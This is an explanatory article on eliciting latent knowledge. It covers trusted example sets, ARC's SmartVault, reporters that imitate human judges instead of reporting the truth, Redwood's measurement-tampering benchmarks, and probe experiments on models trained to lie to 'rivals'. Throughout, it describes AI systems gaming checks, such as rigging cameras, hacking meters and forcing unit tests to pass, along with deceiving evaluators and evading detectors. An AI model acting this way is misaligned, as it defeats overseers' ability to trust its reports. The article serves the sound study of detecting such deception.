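# Trusted example sets in eliciting latent knowledge: what they provide and how they fail

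## What is a trusted set, and what problem does it address?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows about a situation, including the parts that its human overseers cannot see. Many proposed methods start from a trusted set, which contains examples that people can vouch for. These may be questions simple enough to have known answers, or episodes in which people are sure that the AI did not interfere with the evidence. Researchers fit a method on these examples and then apply it to the untrusted set, a wider and harder range of cases for which nobody has reliable answers.

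"Latent" here means hidden from the person who asks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that steers by camera and by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The human operator receives both feeds but cannot interpret the raw LiDAR points. The drone's AI can, so it may have a much better idea of an object's size and distance. In other cases the AI has inputs that the human lacks. Either way, the human has to ask the AI and needs some reason to believe its answer.

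### The SmartVault

The standard illustration comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and actuators and is meant to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a clever robbery, so an AI operates them instead.

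This AI's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate predicted videos, a model learns to predict the ratings, and a search procedure looks for action sequences whose predicted videos rate well.

Some of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. One might end with the diamond on its pedestal, and another with a convincing fake, or with an empty pedestal and a camera rigged to show a diamond. The videos look the same, so people rate them the same, and the search doesn't favour the plan that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour adding them, but a sophisticated enough plan might fool all the cameras at once. They also don't want the owner to have to keep adding sensors to protect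 the diamond from the security system itself.

If the predictor correctly predicts that a rigged camera will keep showing a diamond, its internal computation must include information about the rigging. If people could ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get a truthful answer, they could reject every plan that ends in tampering, without understanding how the tampering worked.

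To make such questions possible, Christiano and colleagues add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's existing computation to answer questions in human terms. The reporter needs training data, which a trusted set can provide. A weak AI operates the vault using plans that people can follow from start to finish, and the reporter is trained on questions that people can confidently answer about those episodes. The hope is that it will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI takes over and the plans become too complicated for people to follow.

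Training of this kind could produce either of two very different reporters. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in coarser terms: the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's bag, or out of the country. One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds where the predictor has placed the diamond and converts that location into the person's terms, so it reports the predictor's latent knowledge. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions and gives that as its answer, without using the predictor's map.

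Nobody is fooled in the weak AI's episodes, so the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers there, and correct labels cannot distinguish them. Friedl and colleagues have since proved a general theorem to this effect. The two reporters' answers differ only on plans that would fool a person. On those plans, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe, so the search again rewards tampering with the camera. Recent work still uses this distinction. For example, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model can track the truth internally while its outputs fit whatever an evaluator can observe.

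### The worst case and what to ask for instead

ARC set a very high standard for a solution. Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a situation in which it fails. The breaker needs only one plausible counterexample and does not have to show that it is likely. The builder must then show that the scenario makes no sense or propose a better strategy. The builder's first strategy is to train a reporter on easy questions, and the human simulator is the counterexample that defeats it.

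The breaker's counterexample must be one where the model understands the question and gives an unambiguously wrong answer despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. A robber swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with the original is a clear case. If the robber instead replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, the right answer is no longer obvious. Christiano and colleagues call this restricted problem "narrow" ELK. It covers straightforward questions about concrete facts and excludes borderline cases.

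*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives two reasons for focusing on the worst case. The main one is that a method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may work well up to roughly human level and then break down quickly, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. The other is that the worst case may be easier to study, since researchers can test ideas against simple imagined systems without waiting for experiments on messy real ones.

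These are reasonable grounds for a research programme, but a counterexample shows only that a strategy can fail, not how often it would fail on the systems that companies actually train. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy cases would be honest, since the most natural way to answer may be to translate what the model already understands. They write that if they were handed a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would train many reporters in different ways, some of them on a small amount of extremely carefully prepared data, and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter reported tampering. They thought this might plausibly work for straightforward questions, but almost certainly not for large models that carry out some learned search or optimisation.

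Relaxed versions of ELK require a method to succeed on realistic systems, and they give it some help that the worst case does not guarantee. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, aims at a relaxed version called average-case narrow ELK. It assumes that overseers can measure the outcome they care about in several ways, and that they have a trusted set, which is a set of episodes free of tampering.

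So the easy examples that fail in the first round of ARC's game may still be quite useful under the relaxed standard. That depends on what real training produces from them, which has to be tested by experiment. ARC has kept its worst-case ambitions but no longer focuses on reporters. A 2026 account of its agenda, written by one of its researchers and published by ARC, concentrates on estimating from a model's internal workings how often it would fail catastrophically. The account describes detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons as an optional part of the agenda that is mostly on hold.

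### Measurements, positives and probes

Roger and colleagues turned the SmartVault into a dataset, which supplies most of the vocabulary used here. Each example is a short Python program in which a "vault" is a list that initially holds a diamond object. A protector and a robber each take actions, and the program then prints three measurements: whether the shiniest thing in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest is as hard as a diamond, and whether the vault's text description contains the word "Diamond". The ground truth is whether a diamond object is still in the list.

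Measurements are indirect and imperfect evidence of an outcome. Measurement tampering means making several of them indicate a good outcome that did not happen. Beyond the vault example, an AI that writes code can force the unit tests to pass without completing the task, and an AI that runs a power plant can hack the electricity meters.

| What happens in the code | Diamond still there? | Shine, hardness, text | Kind of case |
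|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | Yes | Good, good, good | Real positive |
| The protector adds shiny glass; the robber takes the glass | Yes | Good, good, good | Real positive |
| The robber takes the diamond | No | Bad, bad, bad | Negative |
| The robber takes the diamond; someone has rigged only the text description | No | Bad, bad, good | Mixed |
| The protector rigs shine and text and adds a rock as hard as a diamond; the robber takes the diamond | No | Good, good, good | Fake positive |

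An example is positive when all its measurements look good, whether or not a classifier's prediction about it was right. A positive is real if the measurements look good because the outcome happened, and fake if they look good even though it didn't.

Let *y* be the ground truth and *m*₁, *m*₂, *m*₃ the measurements. Roger and colleagues assume that every measurement equals *y* on every example in the trusted set, so only cases like the first three rows of the table can appear in it. The untrusted set can contain cases like any of the five rows, and nobody knows *y* for them at training time. Overseers cannot label a random sample of the untrusted set because they do not understand its cases well enough.

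The task is to distinguish the second row from the last row without having seen any labelled examples of the last. Roger and colleagues start with a language model that reads the code and has learned to predict the measurements. Several of their methods then attach a probe to this model. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing its output. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a single score, such as how likely the diamond is to really be there.

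A probe can be thought of as a very simple reporter that answers a single question. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes ELK itself as the search for patterns in activations that correspond to the truth. This fairly describes much recent work, but it makes an assumption about how models store what they know. Christiano and colleagues point out that if a single neuron stood for the presence of the diamond, one could simply look at it. They worry about cases in which "diamond" corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's internals, which a small classifier may be unable to express. Even a simple signal could mean "a human would think there is a diamond".

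Researchers usually grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Roger and colleagues use it to measure how well a detector ranks real positives above fake ones. Suppose a detector gives two real positives the scores 0.9 and 0.6, and two fake positives 0.7 and 0.2. The real case scores higher in three of the four possible real-fake pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a figure well below 0.5 means the detector ranks the cases backwards. AUROC measures only ranking, so even a detector with a high AUROC needs a sensible threshold, below which a score raises the alarm, before anyone can use it.

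### Trust in the label and trust in the cause

Writers use the term "trusted example" in different ways. Sometimes they mean a question whose labeled answer they are confident is correct. Other times they mean a case where they are confident that the measurements look good because the outcome happened.

ARC's original training set requires trust in the label. Christiano and colleagues allow the weak AI to attempt sensor tampering now and then, provided that the attempt is extremely obvious to the people watching. Such an episode goes into the set with the correct label, that the diamond is gone. Easy-to-hard generalization requires the same kind of trust, because researchers train on easy examples with reliable labels and hope for correct answers on hard ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026)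 set up their experiments this way, with labelled examples of an easy task and unlabelled examples of a much harder one. In one case they train a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and hope that it will recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems. These experiments involve no measurements, so researchers don't need to ask what caused a measurement to look good.

ARC's 2022 proposal *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* is the clearest example of trusting a set for the cause behind what it shows. It starts from a dataset of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault, always because it actually does stay there. The general approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is to work out how the model comes to predict this appearance on the trusted data, and then to flag any new case in which the same appearance arises in some other way. One obviously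 tampered episode with a correct label would do no harm in a set built for its labels, but here it would count as part of what is normal.

Redwood's trusted set falls between these. It contains both good and bad outcomes (in the diamond data, half of the trusted examples end with the diamond gone) but no tampering. Since the measurements always match the truth, they can serve as labels, and people also vouch for what caused the measurements. Roger and colleagues give two reasons for leaving tampering out. First, somebody would have to establish the truth about each tampered example by a further check, such as human judgement, and they want methods that would still work if that check could be fooled too. Second, people may find it too hard to construct a case in which every measurement has been tampered with and still understand it well enough to be sure of the answer. They admit that these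 reasons apply less to partial tampering, which they excluded mostly for simplicity.

Trust in the cause of an episode's good measurements is a more demanding assumption than trust in its label. A camera can be rigged to show a diamond while the real diamond sits safely on its pedestal, so the label can be right even when the image comes from tampering. In half of the diamond examples that Roger and colleagues generated for the Redwood data, the diamond was present but at least one measurement would have looked good without it. They kept these examples in the training data but removed them from the data on which they scored their detectors. The cause is also harder to verify, because a person who checks only labels, say by opening the vault and looking, would pass every such episode.

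### Where trusted examples could come from

The most natural source of a trusted set is an early stage of training. Developers train many systems first to imitate human demonstrations, then improve them with reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that score well. Roger and colleagues suggest that the trusted set could come from the imitation stage, when overseers understand what the model is doing and can rule out tampering. After reinforcement learning, the model's behaviour may become so hard to decipher that overseers can no longer tell if or when tampering happens.

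The trusted examples could also come from ARC's weak AI, whose plans are simple enough for people to follow even if it never copied anyone. Christiano and colleagues also consider having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool observers. The operator knows the plan and can label it correctly, so the set can include tampering that an observer would miss. It still cannot include tampering that no person would think of.

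Short programs offer something similar for code. In another of their datasets, where the question is whether a function is correct and the measurements are test results, Roger and colleagues put functions of four lines or fewer in the trusted set. Some of these functions were wrong but still passed at least some of their tests, and the researchers used a separate source of right answers to remove them. A developer who relied on short programs in practice would have no such source and would have to find the wrong functions by hand or leave them in the trusted set.

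Checkable questions are the easiest source of trusted examples. Arithmetic comparisons and simple factual statements have undisputed answers, and one can collect as many as one likes. But using them ensures only that the labels are correct, and they may have little to do with the question an overseer wants answered.

In each case people can vouch for the examples because they are simple, but need help with more complex ones. The assumption can therefore fail in four ways. The trusted set may be too small to steer a method towards the truth rather than some other feature that fits the same examples. It may lack coverage, meaning that the cases to be judged involve kinds of situation, or causes of good-looking measurements, that the set does not include. It may be contaminated, because people vouched for examples that were tampered with or wrongly labelled. And it may go out of date once the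 system is deployed, when new tasks or new behaviour produce a distribution shift, a difference between the data developers fitted the method to and the data they now use it on.

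## Can a perfectly clean trusted set pin down the truth?

A classifier trained on a very large, error-free trusted set may still learn something other than the truth. We can see why by comparing two classifiers for the diamond programs. The truth classifier answers yes when a diamond object is still in the vault, and the appearance classifier answers yes when all three measurements look good.

| Program | Truth classifier | Appearance classifier |
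|---|---|---|
| Trusted: nobody does anything | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted: the robber takes some glass and leaves the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted: the robber takes the diamond | No | No |
| Untrusted: the robber takes the diamond; someone has rigged one measurement | No | No |
| Untrusted: the robber takes the diamond; someone has rigged all three | No | Yes |

Training looks for a classifier *f* with a low average loss on the trusted examples:

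L(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is a program, *y*ᵢ is its label, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Call the truth classifier *t* and the appearance classifier *a*. On every trusted example, *t*(*x*ᵢ) = *a*(*x*ᵢ), so every term in the sum is the same for both, and L(*t*) = L(*a*). This holds for any number of trusted examples. Holding some back as a test doesn't distinguish the two classifiers either, because they agree on those too.

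Roger and colleagues' diamond training data contain 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 2,000 are fake positives. The two classifiers would agree on all the trusted programs and on nearly all the untrusted ones that are not fake positives. They would disagree on the fake positives, which are the cases a tampering detector has to catch.

Statisticians call this an identification problem. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but an identification problem remains however much data of the same kind one collects. In a sense every dataset has this problem, since countless rules, most of them absurd, fit any finite set of examples. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". They set such rules aside because they expect ordinary training methods to discourage them. A rule that tracks appearance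 is harder to dismiss, because appearance is a natural thing for a model to compute. Whether training produces that rule or the one that tracks the truth depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some rules over others that also fit the data.

Friedl and colleagues build this dependence into their theorem. They consider an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would err in at least one situation outside it. They prove that if the training strategy is indifferent among all agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. In their example, an engineer labels snippets of code as correct or incorrect and gets every training label right. A model could learn from these labels to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, and the two would differ only on code with bugs too subtle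 for the engineer to spot.

The theorem assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so the problem arises even when there is no obstacle to translating between their concepts. But it shows only that a bad outcome is possible when training has no preference among models that fit the data equally well. Real training methods have inductive biases, which might favour honesty or work against it, and developers can examine a model's internals as well as its answers.

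### ARC's three attempts to widen the set

ARC's baseline strategy of training a reporter on questions that people find easy has the same weakness. Christiano and colleagues analyse it by assuming, for simplicity, that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which ones directly influence which. Given some observations, one can use the network to calculate how likely each variable's values are. The direct translator calculates the person's variables from the predictor's, while the human simulator infers them from the actions and the predicted video alone.

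People made the training labels by watching videos and drawing conclusions, so the human simulator copies the process that produced the labels. If people sometimes get a label wrong, the human simulator has a lower loss than the direct translator. But Christiano and colleagues leave labelling errors aside because the baseline can fail even without them.

An obvious response is to add cases that would fool a human observer, labeled by someone who would not be fooled. ARC considered three ways to do this.

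In the first, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator finds weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, sees that nobody has exploited those, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the training example wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

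This approach can fail because the operator and the observer understand the world in the same way, and the operator merely thought of something the observer overlooked. A reporter could therefore imitate an extremely thorough observer, one who checks for all hundred weaknesses. Such a reporter would make mistakes in training only when the predictor itself missed the operator's trick, and the direct translator would be wrong in those cases too. If the AI later attacked the camera through some fact about transistors that no person knows, the reporter imitating the thorough observer would still say that all was well.

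ARC's next idea is to use AI assistants to improve human understanding. Researchers have proposed several ways to train trustworthy assistants, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. Christiano and colleagues assume that one of these works. An operator who has learned new physics from an assistant can plan tampering that no unaided person could plan or recognise, so a reporter that imitates even the most thorough unaided observer now makes mistakes.

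The predictor and people still learn in different ways. The predictor learned by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its loss. People and their assistants learn more as scientists do, through hypotheses, experiments and explanations. Christiano and colleagues compare a future AI that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why they fold that way, and suggest that the second might cost much more to train. They want a solution that adds little to the cost of training the AI. Within that budget, the assistants may be unable to teach people everything the predictor has learned, and a reporter could imitate the best-informed person the budget allows.

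The last idea, which ARC calls imitative generalization, is to let people benefit from gradient descent directly. It searches for the change to a person's model of the world that would let the person make the best predictions. The operator then adopts the improved model, uses it to run the vault, and labels the outcomes. If the search is as good as the training that produced the predictor, the operator should then know everything the predictor has learned.

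This fails if the best model does not represent the things people care about. People think in terms of diamonds and robbers, but the best predictive model might describe only atoms, or use concepts for which people have no words. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. A person who adopted such a model could predict the video very well and still be unable to say whether it contained a diamond. Christiano and colleagues think people might recognise the right translation if they saw it, but have no general account of how. Finding that translation would still require searching for a good reporter, which was the original problem.

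Each attempt rules out a bad reporter that the previous training set allowed, and the remaining counterexamples need stronger assumptions about the AI. After the first attempt, the AI must know something that no person knows, and by the last, it must represent the world in a way that people cannot understand. If a clever engineer could have invented most of an AI's tricks, labels from an operator might cover a large share of the danger, but partial coverage doesn't count under ARC's worst-case standard.

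### An experiment with two matching labels

ARC's counterexamples concern imagined systems, but the same ambiguity appears in real language models. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) put a secret bit, 0 or 1, in a model's system prompt. A user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each trial has its own code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to print.

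Jayabahu trained linear probes on the model's activations at the point where it is about to answer. On ally trials, the true bit is always the same as the answer the game prescribes. A probe trained on these trials to detect the truth therefore uses the same activations and labels as one trained to detect the prescribed answer, so the two probes are the same. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing". The ally trials correspond to a trusted set, and the prescribed answer corresponds to appearance.

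On rival trials the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to one. Swapping the positive and negative labels reverses whether each positive-negative pair is in the right order, and a tie counts as half either way. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.4 to two rival trials where the bit is 1, and 0.3 and 0.9 to two where it is 0. Only one of the four pairs (0.4 and 0.3) is in the right order for truth, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The other three are in the right order for the prescribed answer, so the AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.75.

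This follows from the labels alone, but only an experiment could show whether a real probe would score above or below 0.5. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, until it lied to rivals on every trial. The reward was 1 for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 for lying to a rival, with penalties for lying to an ally or telling a rival the truth. Over three training runs, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on new rival trials at the model's final layer, which means they ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards. Jayabahu also fitted probes on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label throughout, and these scored 1.000 in all three runs.

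The mixed probes, which are simple linear classifiers, could still recover the bit from the same activations. The model had therefore neither learned to hide the truth nor stopped representing it, though the 0.006 alone might suggest either.

| Model | How often it lied to rivals | Probe fitted on allies only | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
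| Gemma-2-9B, told in its prompt to deceive rivals | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards, larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards, original settings | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained with rewards | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models in the table had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, which is false about half the time. Their ally-only probes did track the truth on rival trials, so matching labels do not force a probe to follow the prescribed answer. Which answer it follows depends on other influences, which here included details of how Jayabahu had trained the model. The two Llama models started from the same base model and played the same game, but one probe scored 0.056 and the other 0.815. Depth also mattered, since in the models with inverted probes that Jayabahu plotted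 layer by layer, ally-only probes reached 1.000 at some earlier layer and reversed only at later layers.

Jayabahu showed this even more directly, without reinforcement learning. A single Llama-3.1-8B model played a simpler version of the game, without the letter codes, under differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording, then froze it. This probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials under the 14 other wordings, whereas probes fitted separately for each wording scored between 0.080 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080.

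These two real classifiers had perfect records on trusted examples but ranked other examples in almost opposite order. A developer who tested them only on ally trials would have had no reason to prefer either. Freezing a probe does not reliably fix this. When Jayabahu applied frozen mixed probes from the main game to a version in which the model has to work out the bit for itself, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on that version reached 1.000.

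The mixed probes trained on about 700 examples and the ally-only probes on about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them at equal numbers. The experiment shows that the truth was recoverable, but not how much of the mixed probes' improvement came from separating the two labels rather than from having more data. The mixed probes also needed rival trials with correct labels. A developer who has not yet caught a model deceiving anyone may have no such examples, and Jayabahu offers no way to do without them.

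It is also unclear what the mixed probes detected. The system prompt states the bit outright, so they may have picked up a leftover copy of the prompt rather than anything the model had worked out. In the harder version, the model has to derive the bit, for example from the lengths of two queues and a rule given in the prompt. Mixed probes on a Gemma model were at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is some evidence that they can also detect an inferred fact. But none of the models Jayabahu tested on this version reliably deceived rivals. The most striking result, a probe scoring near zero on a model that always lies, has so far been found only when the model could copy the bit from the prompt.

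### Adding examples of tampering

Jayabahu's remedy was to include cases where the truth and its rival explanation differ. For measurement tampering, this would mean adding fake positives with correct labels. Roger and colleagues do not expect a real trusted set to contain any, since people may be unable to construct or verify them. They think people could probably produce examples of partial tampering, in which only some of the measurements are false, and suggest that developers add these when applying the methods in practice.

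An AI in training gets low rewards when its measurements contradict each other, so Roger and colleagues expect it to produce mostly real successes or complete tampering, with few cases in between. Human-made examples could fill this gap. Roger and colleagues also suggest retraining the AI in a test environment where tampering causes less harm, with a weaker penalty for contradictory measurements, so that it tampers more often but less thoroughly.

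Examples with partial tampering only partly solve the identification problem. In a program where the robber steals the diamond and someone has rigged only the text description, the correct label is no. The appearance classifier also answers no, because the other two measurements look bad. Adding a thousand such programs would rule out a classifier that looks only at the text, and adding programs with two rigged measurements would rule out one that goes by the majority, but a classifier that requires all three measurements to look good would still fit every example.

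Examples of partial tampering are also useful because they show how tampering appears inside the model. Roger and colleagues argue that tampering and honest work fail in different ways. If an AI tries to hack two cameras but succeeds with only one, the footage is contradictory. If it honestly tries to protect the diamond and fails, both cameras show an empty pedestal. Contradictory measurements therefore suggest attempted tampering. A probe that learns to recognise such attempts in the model's activations might also recognise those that succeed completely.

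That step from partial to complete tampering again depends on inductive bias. The probe could learn to detect the rigging or just contradictory measurements, which complete tampering doesn't produce. Roger and colleagues call their argument speculative and note that some kinds of tampering might leave no trace even when they fail. They also point out that it cannot handle cases where outsiders try to rig the cameras and the AI stops them, because the signs of attempted tampering may be much the same as when the tampering works.

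Labelled examples of complete tampering would help more, if an operator could supply them. A single one would give the appearance classifier a higher loss than the truth classifier. But a classifier that follows appearances except when it detects the operator's particular trick would still fit the enlarged set perfectly. The set would have to cover enough kinds of tampering to make such classifiers unlikely, and an operator can't determine how many that is from loss alone.

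### Might ordinary training favour the truth?

Many machine learning researchers would reply that none of this matters much if training tends to produce honest answers anyway. Christiano's 2021 post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* sets out their case. To answer honestly, a model may only need to translate what it already understands, and "answer as well as you can" seems a simpler rule than "predict what a person would say". In Christiano's experience, a large share of the researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect some strategy to make sufficiently capable models generalise honestly.

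If the truth is a simple function of what a model already represents, training may well find it, and there is some evidence for this. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* recounts several studies that found that neural networks fit simpler functions earlier in training, and that strong models trained on a weaker model's flawed labels can correct some of the flaws.

Imitating people's answers can be simpler than reporting the truth, however. In his post, Christiano points out that an AI that must predict people for other reasons already has most of what it needs to imitate their answers, while it may have to build a translation of its own thoughts from scratch. In *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), researchers at Redwood similarly consider it very likely that "what humans think" will be more prominent than "what is true" inside models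 that learned from human text, or from measurements that were often false. They accept that no method can succeed under worst-case assumptions about a model's internals, so every method has to rely on the internals having some structure. They chose to study tampering because they believe it offers more structure than other cases in which people cannot judge an AI's answers.

One could also try to change the inductive bias. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complex reporters, since the human simulator must contain a whole model of a person while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the model of a person has a fixed size, while the dictionary may grow with the predictor, so the human simulator could be simpler if the predictor is large enough. They thought a penalty on computing time was more promising, because the direct translator can reuse conclusions that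 the predictor has already reached. They could not rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset would make this work, though they found cases in which it would not.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then asked the public for ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals and gives a counterexample to each. One proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly. For example, in a series of robberies, a thief might raise a fake screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, until it goes up between two frames and no frame captures it being raised. At that point the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator answers "stolen" throughout. The penalty works only if similar situations have similar activations inside the predictor. If the predictor stores facts as something like sentences, inserting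 the equivalent of "not" barely changes the activations but greatly changes the situation they describe, so even an honest reporter would have to change its answers abruptly.

 The worst-case argument is right about what clean labels can guarantee, and the optimists may still be right about what many models will do.

Small experiments suggest that the outcome can depend on something as minor as the random seed. In one test from *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct, and the reward partly favoured agreeing with the user. Each prompt described how suggestible the model's evaluator was. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, which had never occurred in training. On average, the model wrongly agreed with the user 22% of the time, compared with 48% after training without these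 descriptions. Of the nine training runs, which differed only in their random seed, six produced a model that used the description as intended and three produced one that kept agreeing with users.

This reward was deliberately flawed, so the experiment did not directly test a clean trusted set. It does show that one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed. A developer who hopes that training will favour the truth needs to check several runs on cases where the truth and its likely substitutes differ. When the real task has no such cases, the closest alternative is a stand-in task whose hard answers researchers know but withhold from training. They use those answers to measure whether training on reliable labels for easy questions generalises to hard ones.

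## How do tampering detectors use clean episodes, and how well do they work?

Experimental work on detecting measurement tampering began with a 2023 benchmark by Roger and colleagues, who built four stand-in tasks of this kind. They know the truth about every example but keep it out of the detectors' training data and use it for scoring. They also train one probe directly on the hidden answers, which gives a rough upper bound on how well the other methods can do.

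### The four datasets

The researchers wrote the templates for the diamond programs by hand. Trusted programs use only 29 easy templates, whose actions never make the measurements look good once the diamond is gone. Untrusted programs also use 76 harder templates, with actions such as swapping the vault for a lookalike or overwriting Python's print function. The dataset has eight versions, each missing a random quarter of the hard actions, so researchers can check whether a result holds for different sets of tricks.

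For the second dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that must earn a certain profit by a deadline. Each story stops after the AI has explained its plan. GPT-4 then predicted what a company auditor would find on the bank's website, in a phone call to the bank, and in the transaction records. These three predictions are the measurements, and the ground truth is GPT-4's answer when asked whether the money would really be in the account. In one fake positive, the AI plans to build a copy of the bank's website and trick the auditor into using it.

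The trusted stories are in very simple English and use a smaller range of plot elements. Roger and colleagues deliberately made the untrusted stories difficult. The AI often makes real money by hacking or forgery, which sounds a lot like tampering, and in some stories outsiders try to convince the auditor that the AI missed its target.

The text properties dataset is the most contrived of the four. Each example contains a passage and a list of rules for rewriting it, such as adding outrage if the passage is about a celebrity. In every example, the last rule is to add joy, confident predictions and a disguised film reference if a condition holds, and a detector has to judge whether it does. The three measurements are GPT-4's answers when asked whether the rewritten passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference. Other rules can add similar material, so all three answers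 can be yes even when the last rule's condition doesn't hold. Trusted examples use only some of the 50 conditions and none of the 15 changes that imitate the last rule's effects.

In the function correctness dataset, each example has a programming problem, between five and ten tests, and a function that may or may not solve the problem. A fake positive is a wrong function that passes every test. For instance, a function meant to add two numbers might double the first one and still pass because the tests only check 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The trusted functions are those with four lines or fewer.

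| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted share | Fake positives in training | Fake positives in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | 25,000 | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | 11% | 13% | 13% |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 25% | 2% | 21% |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% | 40% |

The researchers score detectors on the validation examples. Adding fakes to this set makes the scores more precise without favouring any method, because AUROC doesn't depend on the proportions of real and fake positives. The share of fakes in the training data matters more, because a method that has to learn from fakes has only about 106 of them in the text properties data.

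### Predicting the measurements first

Most of the techniques start by fine-tuning a language model to predict each measurement and whether all of them will look good. This step can use the whole dataset, since the measurements are known for every episode, including those where what really happened is unknown. As with the SmartVault's predictor, the hope is that the model has to work out what happened to the diamond in order to predict well.

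The models were small, from 350 million parameters for the diamond programs to 7 billion for text properties. They predicted measurements with AUROCs above 0.9 on the diamond programs and the stories, but only about 0.75 to 0.85 on the other two datasets.

Roger and colleagues are concerned with cases that no person understands. They expect that asking a capable chatbot whether the diamond is there would, in such cases, elicit what people would think, because nothing in its training text pairs such questions with answers that took superhuman understanding. They agree that asking would solve at least some of their datasets, and GPT-4's answers are the ground truth for the stories. They use a small model trained on measurements as an analogy for an AI that has learned things it didn't get from imitating people.

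### What each technique trains on

| Technique | Examples used to train the detector | What the detector learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the trusted set | All trusted | Whether all measurements look good |
| Measurement predictor on its own | All trusted and untrusted | Each measurement, and whether all look good |
| Trusted-set probe | All trusted, on top of the frozen predictor | Whether all measurements look good |
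| Probing for evidence of tampering | All trusted; untrusted with contradictory measurements | Whether the measurements agree |
| Dirtiness probing | Trusted positives; untrusted positives | Which of the two sets an example came from |
| Probing after concept erasure | All trusted, after an erasure step that uses untrusted examples | Whether all measurements look good |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | All, but with untrusted positives left out of the combined prediction | Each measurement, and whether all look good |

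Fine-tuning a model on the trusted set alone faces the identification problem. Roger and colleagues expect it to work when the untrusted cases are not too different from the trusted ones and the truth is easier to compute than the combined measurement. The measurement predictor can also serve as a detector without further training, if it happens to assign a higher probability to good-looking measurements when nobody has tampered with them.

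The trusted-set probe combines the two. It keeps the predictor's weights fixed and fits a new linear probe on trusted examples, in case the predictor learned to represent the truth from the untrusted data. But the predictor certainly represents appearance too, because it was trained to predict appearance at the same position where the probe reads its activations. The new probe may therefore detect appearance again instead of the truth.

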